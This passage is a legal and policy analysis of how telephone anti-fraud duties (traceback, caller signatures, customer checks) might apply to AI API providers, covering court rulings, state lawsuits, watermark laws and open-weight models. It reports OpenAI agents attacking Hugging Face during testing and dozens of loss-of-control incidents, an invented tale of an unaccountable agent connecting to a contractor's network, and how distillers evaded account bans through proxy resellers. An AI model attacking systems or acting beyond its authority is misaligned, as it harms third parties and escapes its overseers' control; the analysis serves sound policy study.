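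In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against aiding terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It found that the companies had dealt with the group at arm's length, as they did with everyone else, and it compared the companies to phone and email services. It also found that the relatives hadn't identified any legal duty to remove customers who used the platforms for illegal purposes.

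*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned a longer supply chain. Mexico alleged that American gunmakers kept supplying dealers they knew sold guns to cartel traffickers. The Court found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the gunmakers assisted. The gunmakers mostly sold to wholesalers, and the Court did not consider them accomplices merely for failing to control independent retailers. An API provider that sells through resellers could make a similar argument.

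The companies in those cases had mainly general knowledge of wrongdoing. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), by contrast, the internet provider Cox had received repeated notices about particular accounts used to download music illegally. A jury awarded music companies $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court reversed the verdict because contributory copyright infringement requires intent, which knowledge alone does not prove. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or that its service was "tailored to that infringement".

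Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent. But they thought the majority had no good reason to limit liability to those two situations, and would have left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting.

These rulings make it hard to hold an API provider liable for aiding and abetting if it knows only that some customers commit fraud. The provider would face greater risk if it advertised to scammers, built a tool for fraud, or gave a customer special help after learning what the customer was doing. Liability is less clear for a provider that merely ignores repeated warnings about one account. *Cox* would protect it in a copyright case but doesn't control state tort law, and the warnings would be good evidence of negligence.

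Unlike a phone or internet network, which carries a scammer's words, an AI model may write them in response to the scammer's specific request, which looks more like personal assistance. But the company's staff may not know about the request, in which case there may be no conscious participation. Courts will have to decide whether an automated reply can make a company an accomplice without its staff's knowledge.

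Lawmakers can set a lower threshold for liability than the Court did. The telemarketing rule covers companies that consciously avoid knowing what a customer is doing, and the FCC's customer rule applies even when a company doesn't know of a particular illegal call. The majority in *Cox* observed that when Congress creates liability for other people's wrongs, it ordinarily does so expressly. An AI provider that failed to check its customers would be in a much worse legal position if a statute required those checks.

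### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

In 1996, Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If the Ohio scammer posts a fake bank notice on a social network, the network can use this defence. It is less clear that an API provider could use it if its model wrote the notice.

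The argument against protection relies on Section 230's definition of an information content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. A model produces new sentences, so the company that runs it seems at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, using AI-written poetry as an example. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that Google's AI search summaries involve editorial discretion, like a newspaper article, because they rewrite other people's words. They welcome a June 2026 ruling by a German court that Google is liable for the summaries. But that court was not applying Section 230, and its case concerned Google's own errors, not a user's crime.

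Jess Miers, then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite on the website Techdirt in 2023. In her view, a chatbot's answers resemble search results or autocomplete suggestions because they depend on what users ask and on text that other people wrote. Many courts also ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. If a scammer requests a polite letter about an account problem and then sends it to strangers in a bank's name, the scammer arguably supplied everything that makes it illegal.

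Whether a provider is protected from liability may well depend on how much the model added. A provider has a fairly good claim to protection if the model only corrected the spelling in a scammer's message, but a much weaker one if the model wrote the whole message from a one-line request that mentioned the fraud.

Section 230 also bars only claims that treat the company as a publisher or speaker. A victim could argue that the provider was wrong to give a known criminal an account, regardless of what the model then wrote. Courts have rejected some attempts to recast complaints about content this way, so the outcome is hard to predict. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on how Section 230 applies to AI-generated text.

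### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Ten states, including Florida and California, sued OpenAI in 2026. Their suits make three kinds of claim, separately or in combination: that users misused ChatGPT to harm others, that ChatGPT harmed its users, and that OpenAI lost control of its own AI agents.

| | Florida | Eight other states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | June 1 | October 14 | November 16 |
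| Misuse against other people | Mass shootings | Planning of violent attacks | |
| Harm to ChatGPT's own users | Suicide, addiction, loss of critical thinking | Delusions, self-harm, dangerous medical advice | |
| OpenAI's own agents | | | Attack on Hugging Face and other incidents |
| Main legal claims | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Breach of state consumer protection laws | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

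Florida's complaint mixes the first two kinds. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'* quotes a sentence that lists "mass shooters have been aided and abetted" alongside suicides and children's addiction to the chatbot. But aiding and abetting isn't among the claims the article lists from the ten-count suit. It would have been hard to prove after *Taamneh*, while negligence and deceptive practices don't require the state to show that OpenAI took part in a shooting.

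The main example of misuse is a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, says that prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT provided only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*.

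If that is accurate, OpenAI has a reasonable defence to a negligence claim, since the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine. The defence is less useful against a claim of deception, which concerns what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety. In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026).

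The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. The suits mostly allege harm to ChatGPT's own users. The states say OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it.

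That trust allegedly led to violent misuse. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports an allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan attacks, including mass shootings. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and that some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Texas reportedly sued as well, though Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) did not describe its claims.

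California's suit concerns an attack by OpenAI's own agents, not misuse by customers. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. OpenAI says it has published a detailed report and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. Because no outside criminal was involved, OpenAI can't argue that a user's crime was an intervening cause.

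California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, but it could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every consumer. The state also wants court orders and the surrender of profits, which could matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

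Private suits by victims are a better test of liability for misuse. A survivor of the Florida State shooting sued OpenAI in federal court in August (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026). The following month, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 suits. They allege that ChatGPT induced the attacker to act, according to The Guardian (2026). If they can prove it, they can answer the argument that the crime was entirely the attacker's own choice.

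The shooting cases concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI provides directly to users. A victim of someone who used another company's application would also have to prove which model the application ran on and that the API provider, not only the application's maker, had been careless.

### Who should pay?

Several legal scholars favor strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for some harms even if they had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's article cites Renee Henson, who would apply the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities to catastrophic harm from AI, and Gabriel Weil, who combines strict liability with punitive damages. Supporters argue that the company profits from creating the risk and can insure against it, while the user who causes the harm often can't pay. A company that bears the whole loss also has a reason to look for precautions that a court might not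 think to require.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a provider receives only part of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a model answers questions about software weaknesses. The provider earns $1 million, hospitals and other honest users gain $5 million in security that they don't pay for, and criminals use the answers to do $3 million of damage. The total benefit of $6 million exceeds the damage, but under strict liability the provider would pay $3 million to earn $1 million, so it would stop answering. Under negligence, a court could decide that answering was reasonable, and the service would continue.

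These figures are invented, and the result changes if the provider can charge honest users for more of the benefit or find a cheap way to keep criminals out. A negligence rule also leaves the victims with a $3 million loss, and supporters of strict liability can fairly ask why those victims should pay for the hospitals' security.

A middle position is to keep negligence liability but give companies a safe harbour if they meet a recognised standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball, proposes a version in which government-supervised private bodies would certify AI developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse. Matthew Scherer had earlier suggested a harsher incentive, with strict liability ordinarily applying to AI that a specialised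 agency had not certified as safe.

A safe harbour would give providers the certainty that phone companies have repeatedly asked the FCC for. But companies would have a reason to meet its conditions only if they feared being liable without it. Copyright law protects internet providers that, among other things, have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. In *Cox*, Sotomayor and Jackson warned that providers would have little reason to keep meeting those conditions, because they no longer faced a realistic chance of liability. An AI safe harbour would have the same weakness if courts were already unlikely to hold providers liable for misuse. The standard would also have to be demanding enough to prevent harm, or the safe harbour would mainly shield companies from victims' claims.

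Others think only the person who misuses a product should be liable for the harm. Congress took roughly this position on guns in 2005, when it declared that gun companies should not be liable for harm by people who "criminally or unlawfully misuse" products that work as intended. The law still allows some suits, including those where a company caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales. The same argument about AI would be that a general-purpose tool has many honest uses, its maker can't supervise every user, and blaming the maker excuses the criminal.

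The argument for holding only the user liable is most persuasive when the model's help was trivial or the provider could not have recognised the user's purpose. It is much less persuasive when the provider had been warned about a particular user and could easily have responded. Holding only the user liable also leaves victims without compensation when the police can't find the user or the user has no money.

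### Bills in Congress

The federal proposals would settle few of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest. Ramakrishnan describes it as creating a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability principles. This would largely avoid the dispute over whether software is a product. A victim of misuse would probably still have to show that a defect in the model, and not just the user's crime, caused the injury.

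Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly count, but a script that a model wrote at a scammer's request might not, because the model would have done what its user wanted.

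Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act deal mainly with evaluating frontier models and blocking dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. Approval might help a developer argue that it had taken reasonable care in releasing the model, but it would be weak evidence that an API provider had chosen and monitored its customers carefully.

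None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A narrower California law already prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but a provider can still argue that the user was to blame.

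## What would the telephone duties look like for AI providers?

The telephone rules require carriers to do specific things, such as answer traceback requests, whether or not a victim ever sues. A legislature couldn't write similar rules for API providers just by replacing "call" with "request", because each telephone duty relies on some feature of the phone network, and the AI supply chain has only some of those features.

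### Tracing a request

Traceback would become a duty to keep a log of requests and, on a lawful demand, to name the customer who sent a particular one. Suppose the Ohio scammer subscribes to an application made for fraud, which writes scripts and reads them aloud in a synthetic voice. The application's maker buys model access from a reseller. The reseller buys it from a cloud platform, which runs a model that another company developed. A victim saves a voicemail from the bank's supposed fraud team, and the police find a hidden mark in the recording that names the developer and gives a unique identifier. The trace would then go like this:

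| Company asked | Record it would need | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which company was running the model, recoverable from the identifier | The cloud platform |
| Cloud platform | The account, time and identifier of each request | The reseller |
| Reseller | Which of its customers sent that request | The application's maker |
| Application's maker | The user's login, payment details and internet address | The scammer's account |

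A mark under California law identifies the company that created the system, so the trace has to start with that developer, even though it may never have seen the request.

Phone companies can match their records of a call because they all have the same two phone numbers and the time of the call, but AI companies may each give a request a different reference number. If the reseller sends 500 requests a second, a timestamp accurate to the second could match any of 500 requests. The companies would therefore need to pass a shared request number along the chain and record it at every step.

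Providers wouldn't need to keep the text. A hypothetical provider that handles a billion requests a day and stores 200 bytes about each would add about 73 terabytes a year, which is cheap for a large company to store. Customers with zero-retention contracts could keep their text private and still be traceable. But providers would have to keep these logs for much longer than 30 days, since a scammer can keep using a script or recording for months.

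A carrier that answers a traceback request usually names another phone company. An API provider might have to name a person and connect that person to a sensitive question, so it is reasonable to require legal authority rather than a trade group's email. But requiring a separate subpoena at each step would bring back the two- or three-month delays that investigators faced before the Industry Traceback Group existed. A legislature could avoid this by authorising one court order that covers every company in the chain.

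Finding a starting point is harder. If the scammer pastes an AI-written message into an email, the email company has no record that a model was involved. Investigators would have to start with a seized computer, an informant, or a request the provider had flagged.

The last step is weak too, because the maker of a fraud application won't answer honestly, though the reseller would still learn which customer to cut off. Traceback could therefore work well to trace a known request to its sender, but it would often fail to trace a harmful text to the model that wrote it.

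### Marks on AI-generated content

A STIR/SHAKEN signature identifies the company that vouches for a call and indicates how well that company knows the caller. AI would need separate tools for these purposes. A mark can show which system made a piece of content, and a credential can connect an AI agent to a responsible person.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) requires a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio. Where technically feasible, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these duties began on August 2, 2026 and do not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts as a separate one, but only public officials can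 sue.

The Act originally had a strict rule about customers. If a provider licensed its system to another company and learned that the company had removed its ability to add the mark, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. That rule applied for only about two months. On September 30, 2026, California replaced it through an amendment called SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new process:

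1. The provider has 72 hours after learning of the change to end the licensee's authorisation or notify the licensee that it is breaking the law.
2. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must tell the provider which it did.
3. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general.

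A licensee may now have up to seven days instead of four. In return, an honest company gets a chance to correct a mistake. SB 1000 also extended the Act to small providers by removing a threshold of one million monthly users.

The provider has to act only if it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system, and the law expressly doesn't require it to monitor or investigate licensees. This resembles the FCC's 1992 "actual notice" test and has the same weakness, because a provider that never checks on its licensees will seldom know about alterations. The rule also matters mostly for companies that run their own copy of a model, because a customer who only sends requests through an API can't normally change the system on the provider's machines.

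The maker of the fraud application could instead strip the mark from the finished recording. The California governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a new ban on deleting digital watermarks, but the ban is unlikely to deter someone already committing bank fraud.

The EU's rule is broader. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text as well as audio, images and video. The EU adjusted the timetable in a regulation published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duty applied to new systems from August 2, 2026, with a deadline of December 2 for systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

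Companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. The maximum fine is the same as for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Providers may be able to use much the same technology in the EU and California. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* reports that the chairs of the working group that wrote the code's marking rules said these were aligned with California's.

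Text is difficult to mark. One common method makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can detect. A short phone script may contain too few words for a reliable pattern, and a scammer can destroy the pattern by rewording the script.

Marks on recordings can fail as well. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June 2026 draft, quotes the bill's author as saying that some marks can't yet survive file compression, added noise or deliberate attack. Phone networks compress sound, so the police in the Ohio case might find no mark in the voicemail.

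A missing mark also means much less than a missing signature. The FCC can propose that carriers block unsigned internet calls because carriers are supposed to sign them. Blocking all unmarked content would be impractical because it would include people's own letters and photographs. California plans to narrow this gap from 2028, when new cameras and recorders sold in the state must be able to mark genuine recordings.

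Someone also has to look for the marks. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to the California Act requires large social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services to detect them and tell users what they find. It also bars these services from knowingly stripping the marks, much as the FCC wants to stop carriers from routing calls in order to remove their signatures. But the amendment excludes telecommunications services, so the phone company that delivered the voicemail would have no duty to check it for marks.

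Only the provider could identify the customer from the mark, by looking up the unique identifier in its records, but the 2024 Act does not require it to record which account received which identifier. Adding that requirement would make the mark much more useful for tracing. With it, this half of authentication transfers with changes for images, video and audio, but mostly fails for text.

### Credentials for AI agents

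An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or negotiating a purchase. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented story to illustrate the problem of identifying agents. A homeowner lets an AI system improve a slow internet connection, and agents built on several companies' models join in. Months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent calling itself a version of Claude had approved one of the connections, but nobody can say whose agent it was, and some of the others no longer exist.

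The unclaimed agent's name is about as informative as a spoofed phone number. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean a link between each action an agent takes and a human in charge of it, which they compare to banks' customer checks. They also want "thick identity", which would tell agents apart so that the law could penalise the right one. Telephone-style duties would need only thin identity.

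Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it had a secure digital certificate. The AI system in charge could give other agents limited permissions, similar to the FCC's proposed delegate certificates, which would let a company prove that it may use a number somebody else assigned.

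In a more modest scheme, API providers could verify their customers and issue signed credentials for the customers' agents, without the need for a new kind of company. A bank or shop would check an agent's credential before dealing with it and would learn which provider had vouched for it. If something went wrong, the police could ask that provider for the customer's name. Experience with caller ID grades suggests that providers would vouch too generously unless they faced consequences for issuing wrong credentials.

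Credentials have one advantage over content marks because an agent's action usually has a recipient with a reason to check them. Desai and Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that APIs already help limit what agents can do. For example, an agent that buys something through a shop's API can only do what that API allows. The shop could also ask for a credential at that point and check it, as a terminating provider does for a phone call.

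Credential checks would only help with agents that request access. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in, and no credential check would have stopped them. An A-corp's certificate would matter for a contract or a loan, but a scammer's agent can send a fake bank notice without any legal standing. The registered owner might also be a stand-in, as with some of the shell companies that carry illegal calls. The credential approach transfers to AI agents with changes, and it is likely to work best in ordinary commerce, where both sides want the deal to be valid.

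### Customer checks that rise with risk

The FCC proposes extra checks for high-volume phone customers. Volume is a good warning sign for phone scams because a scammer who wants to reach a million people has to place a million calls. But the scammer may need only one request to an AI system to produce a script or recording for all of those calls. Kramer reached thousands of voters with a single recording of the fake Biden voice. Volume is a more useful sign of AI misuse when every message is different. A million personalised emails of 300 words each would take 300 million words of output, which the provider would see in its billing records.

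*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a volume test, under which companies that rent out computing power would check customers who used more than a set number of computing operations. These companies already measure usage for billing, so they could apply the test without looking at what a customer was doing. The government would revise the threshold regularly, and providers would cooperate to keep customers from evading it. Egan and Heim also wanted to ensure that a legitimate legal entity stood behind each account, partly so that a rogue AI system couldn't rent computers for itself.

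Their scheme covers the development of new models, not the use of finished ones. An API version could count tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge. It would also need a test for capability, since one answer about a dangerous virus could do more harm than a million emails.

California has just adopted a rule of this kind for companies that make genetic material to order. According to the governor, they must verify who their customers are and check what they send them. API providers could also check both who their customers are and what they request. Phone carriers can do much less to check what is said on calls, because federal wiretapping law generally stops them from listening.

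An invented scheme for API providers might look like this:

| Type of use | What triggers the check | What the customer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Low volume on a general model | A payment method and a working phone number |
| High volume | More than a set number of tokens a month, added up across linked accounts | Legal name, registration, address and intended use |
| Sensitive capability | Any use of advanced hacking or biology features | All of the above, an ID for a responsible person, and evidence of relevant work |

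The largest AI companies already make some of these checks, so the main tasks would be to agree on common thresholds and find ways to link accounts. Without those links, a scammer could split one large account into twenty small ones.

California may have created an obstacle to customer checks, perhaps by accident. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 1000 prohibits providers from requiring more personal information for access to their generative AI systems than is strictly necessary for compliance. In the June draft, this meant compliance with the transparency law itself. Read literally, the rule would stop a provider from asking for ID before someone used its voice generator. A court might read it more narrowly, but a legislature that wanted customer checks would be wise to write an exception.

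Under its existing rule, the FCC also judges a carrier by its results, but the comparison with AI providers fails on this point. Regulators can often tell that a call is illegal from facts that have little to do with its meaning. For example, a recorded sales call to someone who never agreed to it in writing is usually illegal whatever the message says. But an AI provider can read all of a request for a bank letter and still not know whether the sender is honest.

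A regulator couldn't count a provider's illegal requests and decide there were too many, except where the output itself is illegal, such as sexual images of children. Phone carriers' identity checks could be adapted for AI providers, but a general duty to be "effective" wouldn't work for most kinds of misuse. The law would have to specify which checks a provider must make, even though publishing the list would help wrongdoers prepare for them.

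### Acting on an official notice

An FCC notice can require a carrier to block certain calls and any that are "substantially similar". An agency could just as easily send an API provider a notice about an account suspected of misuse. The provider would have to investigate, close the account if the misuse was real, and look for other accounts belonging to the same person, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

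However, if a provider blocked every request that resembled the scammer's, it would also block the bank's real fraud team. It could safely block similar requests in a few narrow cases, such as further attempts to clone the voice of a named person who had complained. The duty to act on notice therefore transfers to AI providers for accounts, but mostly not for content.

### Vetting resellers

The FCC's "know your upstream provider" proposal lists what one phone company should find out about another. A carrier would ask the other company for a real place of business and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. It would also ask whether the company or its leaders had been investigated in the past five years, and whether another carrier had refused or dropped the company. The carrier would make these checks before signing or renewing a contract, and again whenever it learned something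 worrying.

These checks are stricter than those the FCC proposes for ordinary customers. The agency thinks carriers can manage them because each carrier takes calls directly from only a few other phone companies. API providers could ask resellers nearly the same questions, but they might have too many resellers to check, depending on who counts as one.

Williams and colleagues point out that the businesses that modify AI models are many and varied, and that their number is growing. A duty to investigate every business that builds an application would cover a large share of an API provider's customers. A narrower duty could cover only businesses that let outsiders send their own requests through the business's account. It would include the reseller and the fraud application in the Ohio case, but exempt a clinic's tool that only turns appointment times into reminders.

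The provider's contract would have to require a reseller to check its own customers, attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests, and answer trace requests. The provider would also need to test the reseller's checks, perhaps by asking for the records of a few randomly chosen customers, because a signed promise is not enough, as Lingo found when it relied on one from Life Corporation.

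Providers have an advantage over carriers here because they can examine what each reseller sends. If most resellers send two suspicious requests per 100,000 and one sends 60, the provider has a reason to investigate that reseller before any victim complains. The reseller may have a good explanation, such as that its customers are security companies, so a high rate should prompt questions rather than automatic removal.

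This duty transfers to AI with few changes and could work better there than it does for telephones, even though an API provider that charges by the token earns more from a busy reseller, just as a carrier earns more from a busy customer.

Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make developers reduce the risks of what other businesses do with their models. But they warn that developers may respond by restricting use too much, and that a regulator may have no way to step in directly if a developer's safeguards fail. A regulator would therefore also need some power over the resellers themselves.

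### A register of sellers

The AI equivalent of the Robocall Mitigation Database would be a register of companies that sell access to models, including resellers. Each company would list its owners, describe how it vets customers and name a contact for traces. Cloud platforms would have to check the register before supplying a company that sells model access. If the regulator removed the reseller in the Ohio case, every platform covered by the rule would have to stop serving it.

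California's 2025 amendment is a partial precedent. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required marks. They must refuse another business's product, as carriers must refuse unlisted phone companies. But the amendment created no register, so each website has to find out for itself whether a system adds the marks, and the word "knowingly" excuses websites that don't check. With a register, a website could check in seconds whether a company was listed.

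Exclusion would still be much weaker than it is for telephones. A small carrier needs other carriers' networks to reach most people, but AI companies do not interconnect. A provider with its own model and computers could therefore keep serving customers after being removed from the register. A foreign platform might also ignore the register, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers would never encounter it.

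The register also wouldn't stop a banned user from opening an account with another provider. A shared list of banned people might, but one company's mistake could then shut someone out of every major AI service. The phone database avoids that danger because it lists only companies.

A register can therefore be adapted for resellers, because they depend on someone else's model, but it doesn't work for a provider that depends on no other company. The regulator would also have to verify a company's owners before listing it. Otherwise a banned reseller could return under a new name, as removed phone companies can.

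## Would such duties reduce AI misuse?

Under Kraakman's third condition, it makes sense to hold a gatekeeper liable only if it can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever alternatives wrongdoers have. Phone carriers meet this condition only in part, since many illegal callers changed routes or companies when the duties took effect. But a caller still needs some carrier to reach a victim's phone, while someone rejected by one AI API provider can return under a false name, buy access from somebody else, or run an open-weight model without a provider.

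Probably no duty on API providers would meet a strict reading of the condition. A more useful test is how much worse the wrongdoer's next option is in price, effort or quality, which varies a good deal by type of misuse.

### False names and resold accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on false accounts. It reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. They were training their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. AI companies often distil their own models, but these three were breaking Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

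The companies gained access to Claude through proxy services, which resell access to it and other leading models. These services spread requests over many accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

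The three companies averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so an extra check for high-volume customers would probably have missed many of the accounts unless Anthropic had counted linked accounts together. Moonshot's average was higher, at several thousand or more, because it used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges.

This case shows how easily a determined buyer can get past a provider that asks most customers for very little information. It doesn't test a general duty to verify customers, because Anthropic had not yet begun its identity checks.

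Verification would raise the price of a false account. Suppose a false identity good enough to pass costs $50 (an invented figure). Replacing all 24,000 accounts would then cost $1.2 million, which a large AI company could afford. The Ohio scammer, who needs one script for a million calls, would pay $50 once, a negligible expense. Verification would most hurt a business that needs many accounts and earns little from each, such as a reseller offering cheap access to petty criminals.

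Criminals do use such resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on November 24 that it had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The NCSC said attackers were saving money largely by combining widely available hacking frameworks (programs that direct AI agents through an attack) with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because attackers can use either source, shutting down the resellers would push some attackers towards open models without stopping them.

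Vetting resellers, as described earlier, would reach only those that admit to being resellers. Illegal resellers pose as ordinary customers or use access keys stolen from honest customers. Identity checks can't detect a stolen key, because the account belongs to a real business that has passed them. The provider has to notice a sudden change in how the account is used.

Finding a hidden reseller therefore depends mostly on linking accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronised pattern. Technical details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. A duty to share such signs could help more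 than a stricter sign-up form, since no provider sees the whole network.

### Models that need no account

Open-weight models are a harder problem. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a private copy without these safeguards. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because people with the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again.

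This would matter less if open models were much weaker than closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the overall gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI had put the average overall gap at four months.

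The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held. Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

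For a particular misuse, though, the size of the gap between closed and open models matters less than whether open models are already good enough for it. A duty on providers of closed models can deny a wrongdoer only the help that open models can't yet give. The duty can therefore reduce that misuse only from when a closed model can first do the task until an open model can.

API providers can no longer control access to voice cloning and bulk scam text. Kramer's fake Biden recording was already cheap to make in early 2024. Writing a convincing bank message about a suspicious payment takes no advanced reasoning, so even a model three years behind the frontier can do it. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* argues that open models are already powerful enough for many kinds of misuse, so policy on those kinds has to concentrate on their effects.

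Breaking into a well-defended network is different. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would have found it harder through the API. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra already shared first place in Epoch AI's general ranking in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If open models stay six or seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra on such networks by about mid-2027.

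Many attacks don't need a model that strong. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out what the fix repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. According to Martin, none of the attacks the NCSC has seen exploited a new weakness.

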